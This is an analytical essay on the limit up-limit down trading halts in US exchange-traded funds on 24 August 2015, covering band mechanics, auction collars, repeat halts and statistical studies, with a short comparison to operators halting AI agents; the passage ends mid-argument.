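# The costs of false and excessive halts: the ETF trading halts of 24 August 2015 and their lessons for AI agent platforms

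## Trading halts, exchange-traded funds and what counts as a false halt

A trading halt is a compulsory stop to the buying and selling of a security. An exchange may order one manually, or a rule may trigger one automatically when a price moves too far too fast. A halt gives traders time to think and buyers time to arrive. The drawback is that, until trading resumes, nobody can trade the security or learn what it is worth. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those halts were in exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most such products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like a stock. Companies that run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, face a related problem, because stopping an agent can prevent harm but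 can also cause it if the stop comes at the wrong moment.

The rule behind the 2015 halts, limit up-limit down (LULD), grew out of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place within twenty minutes at prices at least 60% away from their levels just before. Prices then recovered, and the exchanges cancelled the trades after the close. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), written by two staff members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, describes the rules that followed. The exchanges first phased in single-stock circuit breakers between June 2010 and June 2011. If a share moved 10% within five minutes, its listing exchange paused it for at least five minutes. These breakers reacted to trades, so they could act only after a bad trade had happened, and a single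 mistaken trade could stop a healthy market. LULD, which replaced them, reacts to quotes instead. It came into force on 8 April 2013 for the larger securities, and by May 2014 it covered nearly all US shares and funds for the whole trading day. LULD acts on one security at a time. A separate market-wide breaker stops all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and by March 2017 a breaker of that kind had fired only once, in October 1997.

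### How limit up-limit down worked in August 2015

The Federal Register (2012) contains the full text of the LULD plan and the SEC's order approving it. The plan starts from a reference price, which is the average of a security's trade prices over the previous five minutes, with each trade counted equally whatever its size. At the start of the day there are no earlier trades to average, so the opening price on the listing exchange serves as the first reference price. In August 2015, if a security opened with quotes but no trade, the first reference price was the midpoint between the opening bid (the highest price a buyer would pay) and the opening offer (the lowest price a seller would take).

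Central data processors recompute the average continuously, but the official reference price changes only when the new average differs from the old one by 1% or more, and each reference price stays in effect for at least 30 seconds. The exchanges wanted the 1% rule to limit the volume of quote messages. A trade association for securities firms objected, correctly, that the rule left the real margin nearer 4% than 5%. For example, if the reference price is $100 and the lower limit is $95, a slip in the average to $99.10 does not change the reference price, and a further fall of 4.1% takes the price to the limit.

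The price band extends a percentage above and below the reference price, and that percentage depends on the security's tier. Tier 1 contains S&P 500 and Russell 1000 shares, exchange-traded products with average trading above $2 million a day, and unleveraged products that track the same benchmark as one of those products. Tier 2 contains everything else. For securities priced above $3, the band is 5% in Tier 1 and 10% in Tier 2. Both double in the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the day, when prices normally swing more. Cheaper securities and leveraged funds have wider bands. The limits for a reference price of $100 are as follows.

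| Time of day | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 to 9:45 | $90 to $110 | $80 to $120 |
| 9:45 to 3:35 | $95 to $105 | $90 to $110 |
| 3:35 to 4:00 | $90 to $110 | $80 to $120 |

A Tier 1 fund with a reference price of $100 may trade between $90 and $110 at 9:40 but only between $95 and $105 at 9:50, because the permitted range halves at 9:45 whether or not anything has happened to the fund.

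Suppose the price of that fund falls at 9:50. The best offer drops to $95, the lower edge of the band, and the best bid drops to $94.60, a price at which trading is not allowed. The fund has entered a limit state. The reference price freezes, and for the next 15 seconds trades can take place only at $95. If buyers take every share offered at that price, or the sellers withdraw, ordinary trading continues with a new band. If any of those offers remain after 15 seconds, the listing exchange must declare a pause. The same procedure applies in reverse when the best bid rises to $105. Moise and Flaherty report, from the exchanges' own data, that most limit states ended within the 15 seconds, so this step filters out many brief gaps that the older breakers would have turned into full halts.

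Trading can also stall without reaching the limit state. If the best bid falls below the band while the lowest offer stays inside it, sellers have no buyer they may lawfully trade with, yet the 15-second clock never starts. The plan's term for this is a straddle state. The listing exchange may then declare a pause but does not have to. Moise and Flaherty counted over two million straddle states in Tier 2 securities in less than four months of 2014. The vast majority cleared within five minutes, but more than 4,000 lasted longer than half an hour.

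A pause lasts at least five minutes and applies to every trading venue. Exchanges may still display bids and offers, but no trades can take place. The listing exchange then tries to reopen trading with an auction, which matches the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price. The LULD band does not apply to this auction, but the exchange can set its own limit on the auction price, called an auction collar. If buy and sell orders are too far out of balance, the exchange can delay reopening and keep collecting orders. If there is still no reopening price ten minutes after the pause began, all other venues may begin trading the security.

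If the reopening auction produces a price within the ten minutes, that price becomes the new reference price. Suppose the auction in the example is thin and produces $85, although the fund's basket is worth $96. The new band runs from $80.75 to $89.25, buyers bid the price up to the top of it, and the fund may well pause again. This is one reason to expect halts during a recovery as well as during a fall. If the auction does not happen in time, the old reference price of $100 returns, with triple-width bands ($85 to $115) for the first 30 seconds. A fund that the market now values below $85 immediately hits the lower limit again.

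### How an ETF's price stays near the value of its basket

An ETF has a market price, which buyers and sellers agree on the exchange, and a net asset value, which is the value of the basket divided by the number of fund shares. The two stay close because large dealers profit from closing any gap, though nothing in the trading system forces the two prices to match. Dealers can close a gap because the fund will exchange its own shares for the basket, and the basket for its own shares, in large blocks.

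When a fund's shares trade at $98 while its basket is worth $100 a share, a dealer can buy 50,000 fund shares for $4.9 million and at the same time sell the stocks in the basket for $5 million. It then exchanges the fund shares for the basket with the issuer (a redemption) and uses those stocks to settle its sales, keeping $100,000 less its costs. Its buying pushes the fund's price up and its selling pushes the basket's price down, so the gap shrinks. When the fund trades above its basket, the dealer buys the stocks, exchanges them for new fund shares (a creation) and sells those shares. Creations, redemptions and this arbitrage were already on the SEC's agenda. *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Exchange-Traded Products* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) summarised on 5 August an SEC release that asked for public comment on exchange-traded products.

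During the day most of this work falls to market makers, firms that quote a price to buy and a price to sell and earn the difference. A market maker in an ETF needs live prices for the basket to tell whether $98 is cheap. If stocks that make up 30% of a $100 basket have not opened, and each might open anywhere between unchanged and 10% down, the basket is worth between $97 and $100. A careful market maker will bid below $97, and anyone who has to sell then gets the lower price.

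The other requirement is a hedge. After buying the fund, the market maker wants to sell something that moves with it, such as the underlying stocks, an index future or a similar fund, so that a further fall costs it nothing. It cannot sell stocks that are halted, and a future on a broad index is a poor match for a specialised fund. If the fund itself is halted, the firm may be unable to sell its fund shares for five minutes or more while the price of its hedge keeps moving. Firms that expect this will quote lower bids and higher offers, or stop quoting, and either response makes the price more likely to reach the edge of the band again. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported that after the August halts the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told the agency's investor advisory committee that some products had traded at "sharp discounts" to their net asset values.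 The SEC's *How Can the Markets Best Adapt to the Rapid Growth of ETFs*, a statement to the same committee, left open the question of how to get firms to keep quoting in such conditions.

### False, excessive and repeat halts

A false halt is one that a rule or an operator triggers when, in hindsight, nothing needed stopping. Erroneous trades set off such halts throughout the life of the older single-stock breakers. Under LULD, false halts could also occur when a security opened without a trade, because the reference price was then the midpoint of its opening quotes, which could be far from its real value. An opening bid of $60 and an offer of $100 give a reference price of $80 and an upper limit of $88, so if the security is really worth $98, the first sensible bid is already above the limit. The exchanges later acknowledged that such reference prices had triggered pauses at inaccurate price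 levels, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), and the number of pauses dropped significantly once the rule changed. The same order records a complaint about "extraneous halts" just after 9:45, when the band narrowed before firms had updated their quotes. Over 21% of all limit states and pauses fell in the five minutes after the narrowing. That is a large share for five minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, although some may have been justified, because the opening minutes are turbulent anyway.

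An excessive halt has a valid trigger but lasts too long, covers too much or recurs unnecessarily. Covering too little can also be a fault. An earlier New York Stock Exchange mechanism slowed trading only on that exchange while others carried on, so the same share could have different prices across venues.

A repeat halt is a further halt in the same security after it has reopened. It may be necessary because the price is still falling for good reason, or the halt mechanism itself may have caused it, as with the thin auction at $85. On 24 August, 327 exchange-traded products were halted, a little over three times each on average, so for that day repeat halts matter about as much as first halts.

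All three labels require hindsight, "false halt" most of all. When a halt triggers, the exchange has a quote that has been stuck at the edge of a price band for 15 seconds. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, list the possible causes of an extreme price move: a burst of trading, a withdrawal of standing orders from the market, or a general revision of what the security is worth. A price limit reacts the same way to each. The economists Draus and van Achter, cited by Moise and Flaherty, similarly argue that a price trigger cannot distinguish panic selling from selling by holders who have a legitimate need for cash.

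Later prices are only a partial guide to whether a halt was false. Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return, after a pause, to within the band that had applied before it. They took this as a sign that many pauses came from temporary shortages of buyers or sellers. The LULD plan assigns such shortages to the 15-second limit state and reserves the pause for more fundamental price moves, so many pauses look unnecessary by the plan's own standard. But suppose a fund pauses at $95 and reopens at $99. Without the halt, the price might have recovered within another ten seconds, in which case the halt kept everyone from a fair price for five minutes, or it might have dropped to $80 first, in which case the halt saved some small investors from selling there. The recorded prices are the same in both cases. To tell which is more likely, one has to estimate what would have happened without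 the halt, usually from similar securities that kept trading, and the estimate is only as good as the comparison. Even if a halt turns out to be false, the decision to halt may have been reasonable given what anybody could see at the time.

### Halts on agent platforms

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending email, changing files or making payments. An agent platform is the service that runs the agent, connects it to those tools or lets it deal with other agents. A workflow is a series of steps, by one or more agents, in which later steps rely on the results of earlier ones. A platform's operator can halt a single action, a whole agent or the entire service, and the terms false, excessive and repeat apply to these halts with little change.

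The costs differ more. A share trade completes in one step, so a trading halt generally falls between trades, whereas a halt on an agent can interrupt a task. The agent or its user may then have to work out which steps succeeded and redo the rest. A halt can also leave a transaction incomplete, for instance when an agent has paid a supplier but is stopped before sending the delivery address. The closest equivalent in the ETF market is a market maker holding a fund it cannot sell and a hedge whose price is still moving. Lost trust is harder to compare. A trader who dislikes LULD pauses cannot avoid them by moving to another US exchange, because they apply on every venue. A customer who has sat through several pointless halts on an agent platform can switch the safeguard off where the platform allows it, approve every warning unread, or move to a competitor that stops its agents less often.

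## The morning of 24 August 2015

The selling started in Asia, where China's Shanghai Composite index fell 8.5% overnight. Share markets around the world were down 3% to 5% before New York opened on Monday 24 August. Trading in US securities before the official 9:30 start was more than three times its July level, and 366 securities reached their lowest price of the day before then. The last two figures come from Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, the New York Stock Exchange's (NYSE's) own account of the day.

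The first safeguard to take hold was in the futures market. The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, and market makers use it to judge where shares in general stand and to hedge what they buy. Before 9:30 its price could not fall more than 5% below Friday's close. It reached that floor, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), an 88-page note by the agency's staff. For the last five minutes before the opening, market makers had neither a live price for the future nor a way to sell it. (Wilson and colleagues put the fall in the futures at up to 7.1% before the market opened, which the 5% floor rules out. The figure probably belongs to the minutes after 9:30, when wider limits applied.)

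The price floor in the futures market also stopped trading elsewhere. Nadex (2015), a US exchange for short-term contracts on share indexes, halted many of its contracts from about 8:45 to 9:45 because the futures behind them had locked at their limit. Some of these contracts expired at 10:00, so their holders had only about fifteen minutes to get out after trading resumed.

At the NYSE, dealers called designated market makers open trading in each share, partly by hand. They must normally publish a likely price range when a share is likely to open far from its last close. Expecting a rough morning, the exchange invoked a rule that lifts this requirement so that dealers can work faster. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), writing for the asset manager BlackRock, argue that this backfired, because many shares opened late anyway and traders had less information about likely opening prices.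 On an average day in 2015, 98% of NYSE securities were open by 9:35. On 24 August, 54% were open by 9:40 and 71% by 9:45. Until October, the exchange also stopped publishing the balance of waiting buy and sell orders at 9:35 each morning, even for shares that had not opened.

Traders could still buy and sell those shares on other exchanges, but with much less information. NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange in the same group, lists most US exchange-traded products (ETPs). It opened trading in its funds at 9:30 as usual, so many funds began trading before the stocks they held had a price on their home exchange.

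### The first fifteen minutes

SPY, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. By 9:35 it was down 7.8%, its low for the day. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price, so the steepest losses for the market as a whole lasted about ten minutes. SPY closed down 4.2%.

Individual securities fell much further. At some point between 9:30 and 9:45, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies and more than two fifths of Nasdaq-100 companies traded at least 10% below Friday's close. The SEC staff found that 21 of the 41 biggest companies (51%) fell by 10% or more during the day, compared with 30% of the other 4,000 or so.

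Orders to sell at any price, called market orders, drove much of this. Many small investors leave a stop-loss order with their broker, which becomes a market order if the price drops to a chosen level. Suppose a fund trades at $50 and several investors have set stops at $45. A trade at $45 triggers all their orders at once. If buyers want only a few hundred shares near $45 and the next bid is $42, most of the stock sells at $42. That price triggers any stops set between $42 and $45, so orders meant to protect investors from a fall deepen it.

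In the first half-hour, the volume of executed market orders was 6.5 times its July average on the NYSE and 7.7 times on NYSE Arca. The exact number that began as stop-loss orders is unknown, because Arca never accepted such orders and brokers converted them before sending them on. Wilson and colleagues infer that many did. *The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*, a critical comment letter to the SEC, argues that small investors could not have caused a decline on this scale. Without addressing who was selling, SEC staff concluded from the surge in volume as prices fell that much of it came from sellers who paid little attention to what a security had been worth the day before.

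Buyers had mostly withdrawn. The staff measured order-book depth, the number of shares that traders are publicly offering to buy or sell within 19 cents of the best price. In the opening minutes, depth was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for ETPs, while trading volume in nearly every size group of ETPs was more than 400% above normal. With five times the usual volume and a tenth of the usual depth, each standing ETP order had to absorb roughly fifty times as much trading as on an ordinary morning.

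The consultancy McKinsey interviewed a number of market makers for the NYSE about why they had withdrawn, and many said they would have liked to buy more. Hedging was difficult because the futures were at or near their limits and short-sale restrictions had come into force in more than 2,000 securities. Traders usually hedge a fund they have just bought by selling borrowed shares, known as a short sale, and the restrictions allowed this only above the best current bid. Firms also hit internal risk limits that only a person could override.

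Market makers also worried that exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a market maker who buys 100 shares of a fund at $96.00 and sells them at $96.10, a profit of $10. If an exchange later cancels the purchase but not the sale, and the fund has meanwhile recovered to $103, the market maker must buy the 100 shares again at that price and loses $690. In the end, exchanges cancelled very few trades that day, but market makers could not know this at 9:35, so they set their prices to allow for the risk.

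Some of the withdrawal was a kind of false halt. Trading firms program their software to shut down when prices look impossible, sensibly assuming that a faulty data feed is more likely than prices that extreme. Programs designed to trade on gaps of a few hundredths of a percent between the price of a fund and the value of its basket suddenly faced gaps many times larger. Wilson and colleagues think it likely that such programs switched themselves off until someone could check the prices. The data were right, and each shutdown removed a buyer when buyers were scarcest.

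Late NYSE openings cannot fully explain why ETFs traded below the value of their holdings. The SEC staff drew attention to QQQ, which holds only Nasdaq stocks, all of which opened on time. It still fell 17% and traded well below the value of its basket until 9:37. The NYSE goes further and calls the late openings at most a secondary factor, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. For funds that held many NYSE stocks, missing prices must have made an already difficult valuation harder.

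### Why the market-wide breaker did not fire

A 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggers the market-wide breaker, which stops trading for 15 minutes. That morning SPY fell 7.8%, the E-Mini fell 7%, and the value of the stocks SPY holds fell 8%. The official index fell only 5.2%, so the breaker did not trigger.

The gap arose because the index provider generally uses the last price from each share's home exchange. Until an NYSE share had opened on the NYSE, the index kept using Friday's closing price, even if the share was already trading far lower elsewhere. For example, if half the index by value has opened and dropped 10%, and the other half is still counted at Friday's prices, the index shows a fall of 5%. The index did not catch up with the other measures until about 9:42, and by then prices had recovered.

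With live prices the breaker would probably have fired, though this would not obviously have been better. A single halt would have stopped the funds, their stocks and the futures together, so market makers would not have had to price a fund while parts of its basket were frozen. But SPY reached its low at about 9:35 and had recovered its opening price five minutes later. A 15-minute halt called near the low would have kept the whole market shut through a recovery that was already starting. In hindsight that halt might well count as excessive, although it would have been only about a quarter as long as the interruption to some individual funds.

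The market-wide circuit breaker did some harm even though it was never triggered. Market makers told the NYSE's interviewers that the index appeared close to the 7% fall that would trigger a halt, and they feared being stuck for an unknown time with what they had just bought. Some cut their bids for that reason.

### How many halts there were

Accounts differ on the number of LULD pauses that day, but the best-supported figure is 1,278, compared with 39 on a typical day. Novick and colleagues divide the total into 773 halts at the upper edge of the price band and 505 at the lower edge. Wilson and colleagues reach the same total from 1,061 halts in exchange-traded products and 217 in ordinary shares.

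Most of the other figures are rounded or incomplete versions of this one. WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) gives more than 1,200, and *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the fund industry's trade association, ICI, gives more than 1,300, which is slightly too high. *The ETF Stress Test* counts 1,237 halts, 1,046 of them in ETPs. That total is 41 short, probably because its list is missing some halts. Counts of ETP halts also vary slightly, with InvestmentNews giving 1,058 and the NYSE 1,061. These differences don't affect the argument.

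InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reported that an SEC official spoke of 1,278 securities that halted, but 1,278 is the number of halts, and many were repeat halts in the same security. Markets Media carried an estimate that attributed more than a thousand fund halts to the market-wide circuit breaker. That breaker did not trigger that day, and each of the 1,278 halts stopped trading in a single security.

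Of the day's halts, 773 (60%) interrupted rising prices and 505 interrupted falling ones. Wilson and colleagues add that 88% of the upward halts came after 9:45, when the price bands narrow. That is about 680 halts, more than half of the day's total, in securities whose prices were recovering. SPY had completed its rebound five minutes before the first of those 680.

The halts were also very unevenly spread. NYSE Arca called 999 of them, in 302 products, and 697 of Arca's halts (about 70%) were repeat halts in the same product. The 79 products with five or more halts each accounted for 552 of the total.

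### How one halt led to the next

On NYSE Arca, a collar limited how far the price in a reopening auction could move from the last sale. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015), the limits that day were 5% for products priced at $25 or less, 2% for those between $25 and $50, and 1% for those above $50. The exchange described these limits as too narrow.

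Suppose a fund's basket is worth $95 but its last sale, at the bottom of the panic, was at $70. During the pause, buyers enter orders for 100,000 shares at prices up to $95, and sellers offer 20,000 shares at any price. An unrestricted auction would reopen the fund near $95. With a 1% collar, the highest possible price is $70.70. The auction matches 20,000 shares at that price and leaves orders for 80,000 more unfilled.

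With $70.70 as the new reference price, the upper limit after 9:45 is about $74.24. The unfilled buyers immediately bid up to the limit. Hardly anyone will sell a $95 basket for $74.24, so the bids stay there and the exchange must call another pause. The next auction can move the price only 1% from the last sale, and the cycle repeats. Each step follows the rules, and the unfilled orders from one auction make the next halt close to certain.

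For a rough idea of how many halts a recovery needs, suppose that each reopening takes place at exactly the price that caused the halt. The fund climbs from $70 towards $95, and the exchange halts it each time it reaches the upper limit:

| Halt | With 5% bands | With 10% bands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $73.50 | $77.00 |
| 2 | $77.18 | $84.70 |
| 3 | $81.03 | $93.17 |
| 4 | $85.09 | none |
| 5 | $89.34 | none |
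| 6 | $93.81 | none |

After the last halt in each column, the band includes $95 and the fund can trade freely. The climb takes six halts and at least 30 minutes of closed trading with 5% bands, and three halts and at least 15 minutes with 10% bands. If each auction used the full 1% collar, the 5% bands would still produce five halts. A first auction at $95 would have made all of them unnecessary.

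The fall is quicker because it involves fewer halts. On the same assumptions, but with the 10% bands of the first fifteen minutes, a fund dropping from $95 halts at $85.50 and $76.95 and can then trade at $70 without a further halt. Once the bands have narrowed, it needs six halts to return to $95. Part of the difference is that the climb from $70 to $95 is a rise of 36% and the drop only 26%, but most of it comes from the bands narrowing at 9:45. One market maker interviewed for the NYSE described the pattern as "'elevator down' at the open and 'stairs up' at 9:45".

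The narrowing also set off halts directly, but only fifty occurred at 9:45, 4% of the day's total. It had a larger effect on the recovery, almost all of which had to take place inside the narrower bands.

Exchanges handled orders differently during halts, which made the reopening auctions thinner than necessary. According to ICI, some exchanges kept a customer's order until the home market reopened, while others sent it back to the broker. These scattered orders could not meet in the reopening auction, and some reappeared immediately afterwards. An exchange could also resume trading before the central data processor had published the new price bands, so some securities traded without limits for two or three milliseconds. Wilson and colleagues count 4,059 trades outside the bands in 453 securities. The volume was trivial, but in some cases the price dropped sharply in those milliseconds and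 the security immediately halted again.

The SEC staff were more cautious about cause than the market makers. They found that NYSE Arca's narrow limits restricted how fast funds could rebound and may have led to more halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. Their caution is fair, since the halt mechanism does not cause every repeat halt.

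### The low-volatility fund that traded for 112 seconds

SPLV, a PowerShares fund then worth $4.9 billion, holds 100 S&P 500 companies chosen because their prices move less than most. It closed at $36.90 on Friday and fell as low as $20.00 on Monday. NYSE Arca halted it eleven times. *The ETF Stress Test* reproduces the exchange's times for each halt and reopening, and those for the first half-hour follow.

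| Trading began | Next halt | Seconds of trading |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30:00 | 9:30:35 | 35 |
| 9:36:00 | 9:36:15 | 15 |
| 9:42:00 | 9:42:15 | 15 |
| 9:48:00 | 9:48:15 | 15 |
| 9:54:00 | 9:54:32 | 32 |

Assuming the fund opened at exactly 9:30:00, it traded for 112 seconds out of 1,800. The pattern continued until 10:36, when the fund reopened for good. Over those 66 minutes it was open for 217 seconds, or about three and a half minutes.

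Even that overstates how much real trading took place. A pause normally follows a 15-second limit state, so a halt 15 seconds after a reopening means the price was at its limit from the start. Of the 112 seconds in the first half-hour when the fund was not halted, it spent at least 75 in a limit state. That left at most 37 seconds in which buyers and sellers could freely agree on a price, and none of them fell between 9:36 and 9:54.

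RSP, a larger fund that holds all the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts, went through almost the same sequence. Arca halted it ten times, and six of those halts match one of SPLV's to the second. It traded for 180 seconds in its first hour. The exchange's timetable explains the shared pattern much better than news about the companies does. Arca reopened both funds on the same whole minutes, and both prices went straight to the edge of their bands. Some common movement is natural because both funds hold large US companies. But SPY holds the same companies and had regained its opening price by 9:40, while RSP and SPLV kept halting together every six minutes for the next three quarters of an hour.

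The halt list does not show whether SPLV was at its upper or lower limit each time, so some of the early halts may have interrupted a fall. It does show that repeated pauses failed to produce a price at which the fund could trade. By 9:40 buyers had good reason to bid for SPLV, but the auction could not make use of them because its price had to be within 2% of the last sale, the limit for a fund priced between $25 and $50.

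### Who bore the costs

Investors who sold by stop-loss order suffered the clearest losses. Someone with 500 SPLV shares and a stop at $33 expected about $16,500, but received $10,000 if the order filled at the worst moment. The fund's index fell only 4% that morning, according to *The ETF Stress Test*, but that figure understates the fall because S&P's indexes were still using Friday's prices for shares that had not opened. Even if the fund's holdings had lost 10%, they would have been worth about $33 a share. The buyers gained what these sellers lost, so the market as a whole was no poorer, but the sellers lost money by relying on an order that brokers offer as protection.

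The halts caused only part of these losses. The first plunge came from heavy selling into an empty order book, and a trader who sold at $20 in the opening seconds would have done so under any rule. The halts added to the losses where they kept the price low after buyers had returned. In the example above, everyone who sold by market order in the auction at $70.70 received $24.30 a share less than the basket was worth. Without the collar, the waiting buyers would have paid them nearly the full value.

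Market makers faced a different problem, since repeated pauses left them with funds they could not sell and hedges whose value kept changing. Novick and colleagues report that many firms had to restart automated pricing by hand for each security after every halt, and had too few people on duty for a morning with more than a thousand halts. Some stopped trading funds of US shares against the underlying shares altogether. BlackRock is a large issuer of such funds, so it had reason to blame trading rules more than fund design, but market makers gave the NYSE much the same account.

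The halts' effect on holders of options on the funds received less attention. An option is a right to buy or sell at a fixed price, and its value depends on the current price of the fund. US options exchanges generally stop trading an option while its fund is paused. An investor who had bought the right to sell a fund at $35, as insurance against this kind of fall, could neither sell that option nor see what it was worth for most of an hour. The SEC commissioned a study of how the halts affected linked options and futures, *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), though its staff described the method as suited to an exploratory analysis. Options holders' losses are much harder to establish than the length of time they could not trade.

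### What the halts prevented

The best evidence for the halts is how few trades exchanges had to cancel. They cancelled 20,761 after the flash crash of May 2010, but about 20 after 24 August 2015, when the market's main volatility index was higher. Cancellation is a crude remedy, because it takes money from people who traded in good faith and may already have acted on the result. *The ETF Stress Test* is hostile to ETFs, but it credits the halts with preventing a repeat. Of 227 exchange-traded products whose trades exchanges cancelled in 2010, 81 set off halts in 2015, and the letter argues that many of these would otherwise have collapsed towards zero again. It objects that the halts hid a weakness in the funds.

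The comparison cannot isolate the effect of LULD, because regulators had made other changes since 2010. One was a ban on "stub quotes", placeholder bids, sometimes as low as a penny, that market makers posted with no intention of trading. Several of the worst trades in 2010 happened at these prices, and the ban would have prevented many of them without any halts. The 2010 crash also came in the middle of the afternoon, whereas in 2015 traders had known for hours that the opening would be bad. Still, the bands very likely helped, since a price that can move only 10% before trading stops for five minutes has little chance of reaching a penny.

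The protection had large gaps. Six of the 41 biggest companies fell more than 20% below Friday's close soon after opening, and only one of them had an LULD pause. The band is set around the opening price, not Friday's close, so a share that opens 10% down, at $90 instead of $100, can fall to $81 before it reaches the limit, and lower once the reference price has followed it down. The rule did not help anyone who sold General Electric or JPMorgan at the bottom that morning. But most of these shares also recovered without a halt, which suggests that buyers of heavily traded securities can return within minutes if nothing keeps them out.

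The case for the 505 halts during falling prices is reasonably good. Novick and colleagues, who criticise much else about the rule, accept that these pauses curbed the drop. ICI similarly argues that the rules for stopping trade worked and the rules for restarting it did not. The 773 halts during rising prices are much harder to defend. In *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, the fund industry analyst Nadig (2015) took the SEC staff's emphasis on this figure as a sign that the agency would reconsider whether limits should work the same way in both directions. He favoured a change, arguing that ordinary investors worry about sudden falls and hardly at all about sudden rises.

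That argument goes a little too far, because an upper limit protects people who place market orders to buy, as well as short sellers, who may have to buy back shares at any price if a security jumps. A price can also overshoot on the way up when there are few sellers, and at 9:40 the order book was thin on both sides. But this protection depends on a reference price that bears some relation to the security's value. When a fund had just reopened at $70.70 with a basket worth $95, the upper limit of $74.24 did not protect any buyer from paying too much. It prevented buyers from offering more, so sellers in the next auction received lower prices.

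## Statistical studies of halted securities

Researchers have compared the securities that halted on 24 August 2015 with similar ones that did not. These comparisons show fairly clearly which funds halted and how badly they traded, but it is much harder to tell how much of the bad trading the halts caused.

### Which funds paused

Gerig and Murphy, in a study for the SEC's chief economist, examined how the 302 ETFs that paused that day differed from the other 1,267 on the US market. They excluded 246 funds in a category made up mainly of leveraged products, which have unusual price bands, and 397 with gaps in their earlier trading records. Of the remaining 926 funds, 231 paused at least once, and 180 of those first paused before 9:45, when the bands were still at double width.

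For each fund they calculated a volume spike, which is the number of shares traded in the first hour divided by the average for the same hour on the previous four Mondays. They also calculated a liquidity drop from the depth of the order book in the first minute. They define this as the day's depth divided by the usual depth, but the published values, which average 13.9, make sense only as the usual depth divided by the day's depth. On that reading, a fund with a score of 10 had a tenth of its usual depth.

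They then ranked the funds on each measure and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. Funds with the largest volume spikes were 7 times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds with the largest drops in liquidity were 5 times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. The gap was widest for the correlation between a fund's daily returns and those of the S&P 500 over the previous 40 trading days. The most correlated quarter were 21 times as likely to pause as the least correlated, and the published odds imply that about 55% of the most correlated funds paused, compared with under 3% of the least correlated.

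Much of that gap reflects whether a fund holds US shares. Among Tier 1 funds, 51% of US share funds paused, compared with 7% of international funds and 4% of bond and commodity funds. Correlation with the S&P 500 alone cannot explain why so few international funds paused, since theirs averaged 0.73, not far below the 0.84 of the US funds. Gerig and Murphy suggest that investors who want to cut their exposure to US shares quickly will sell US share funds, and that automated trading, which is heavier in those funds, may have made matters worse. Late openings on the NYSE may also explain the difference, since they would have mattered much less to a fund of foreign shares or bonds.

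Gerig and Murphy's claim that a fund's size did not predict a pause is too strong. When they ranked funds by size, the largest quarter were 2.6 times likelier to pause than the smallest, a statistically significant difference that disappears in their regressions. Data from Cornerstone Research, the consultancy that the SEC hired to study the same morning, suggest that it disappears because halts were most common among mid-sized funds, a pattern that a regression will miss if it fits a straight line through size. Halts affected 12% of funds worth less than $1 billion, 31% of those worth between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 22% of larger ones.

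Gerig and Murphy also fitted a model to all 926 funds with four variables: correlation, volume spike, liquidity drop and turnover (the share of a fund's own stock that changes hands each day). They used it to score the 20 funds that follow the S&P 500 most closely, and the seven that had paused had the highest scores. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the model had already been fitted to the same 20 funds, and the lowest score among the pausing funds and the highest among the others both round to 0.43. One fund has a predicted probability of 1.30, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Across the whole sample, the model accounts for only a fifth of the variation.

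The volume spike covers the hour up to 10:30, by which time most of the halted funds had already paused. SPLV was open for only a few minutes of that hour and could not have traded normally, whatever investors wanted. Its volume is partly a result of the halts, so it cannot be treated simply as a cause.

Gerig and Murphy studied pauses instead of price falls because a pause cuts off the price move that triggered it. Their results therefore show which investors the halts affected, mainly holders of US share funds, but not how the halts affected them.

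### Spreads in funds that halted

Cornerstone studied 462 ETFs with listed options. Its breakdown by trading volume shows that 90 of them halted, with one in the most heavily traded group, 23 in the middle group and 66 in the least traded group. Of the 90, 50 halted four times or more. The SEC's cover memo mistakenly gives 90 as the number of funds with no trading pause, but that number was 372.

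The table covers the half-hour from 9:30 to 10:00. The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best offer, or what it costs to buy a share and immediately sell it again. The averages exclude minutes when a fund was halted. The last column gives the fraction of the half-hour in which dealers offered no binding price for options on the fund.

| Halts that day | Funds | Time halted | Average spread | Same half-hour, next five days | Ratio | Options without a firm quote |
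|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 372 | 0% | $0.72 | $0.12 | 6.0 | 2% |
| 1 to 3 | 40 | 35% | $2.03 | $0.12 | 16.7 | 60% |
| 4 or more | 50 | 83% | $2.95 | $0.12 | 24.0 | 95% |

The halts prevented investors from trading the 50 most-halted funds for five-sixths of the half-hour. The wider spreads are harder to attribute to the halts, because they describe the minutes when the funds were open. The fourfold difference in spreads, 24 against 6, therefore does not by itself show that halts made trading four times as expensive.

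### Why a plain comparison misleads

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a fund is already in trouble by the time it halts. Let Y₁ be a fund's spread ratio with the halts it had, and Y₀ the ratio the same fund would have had without them. The gap between halted and unhalted funds then has two parts:

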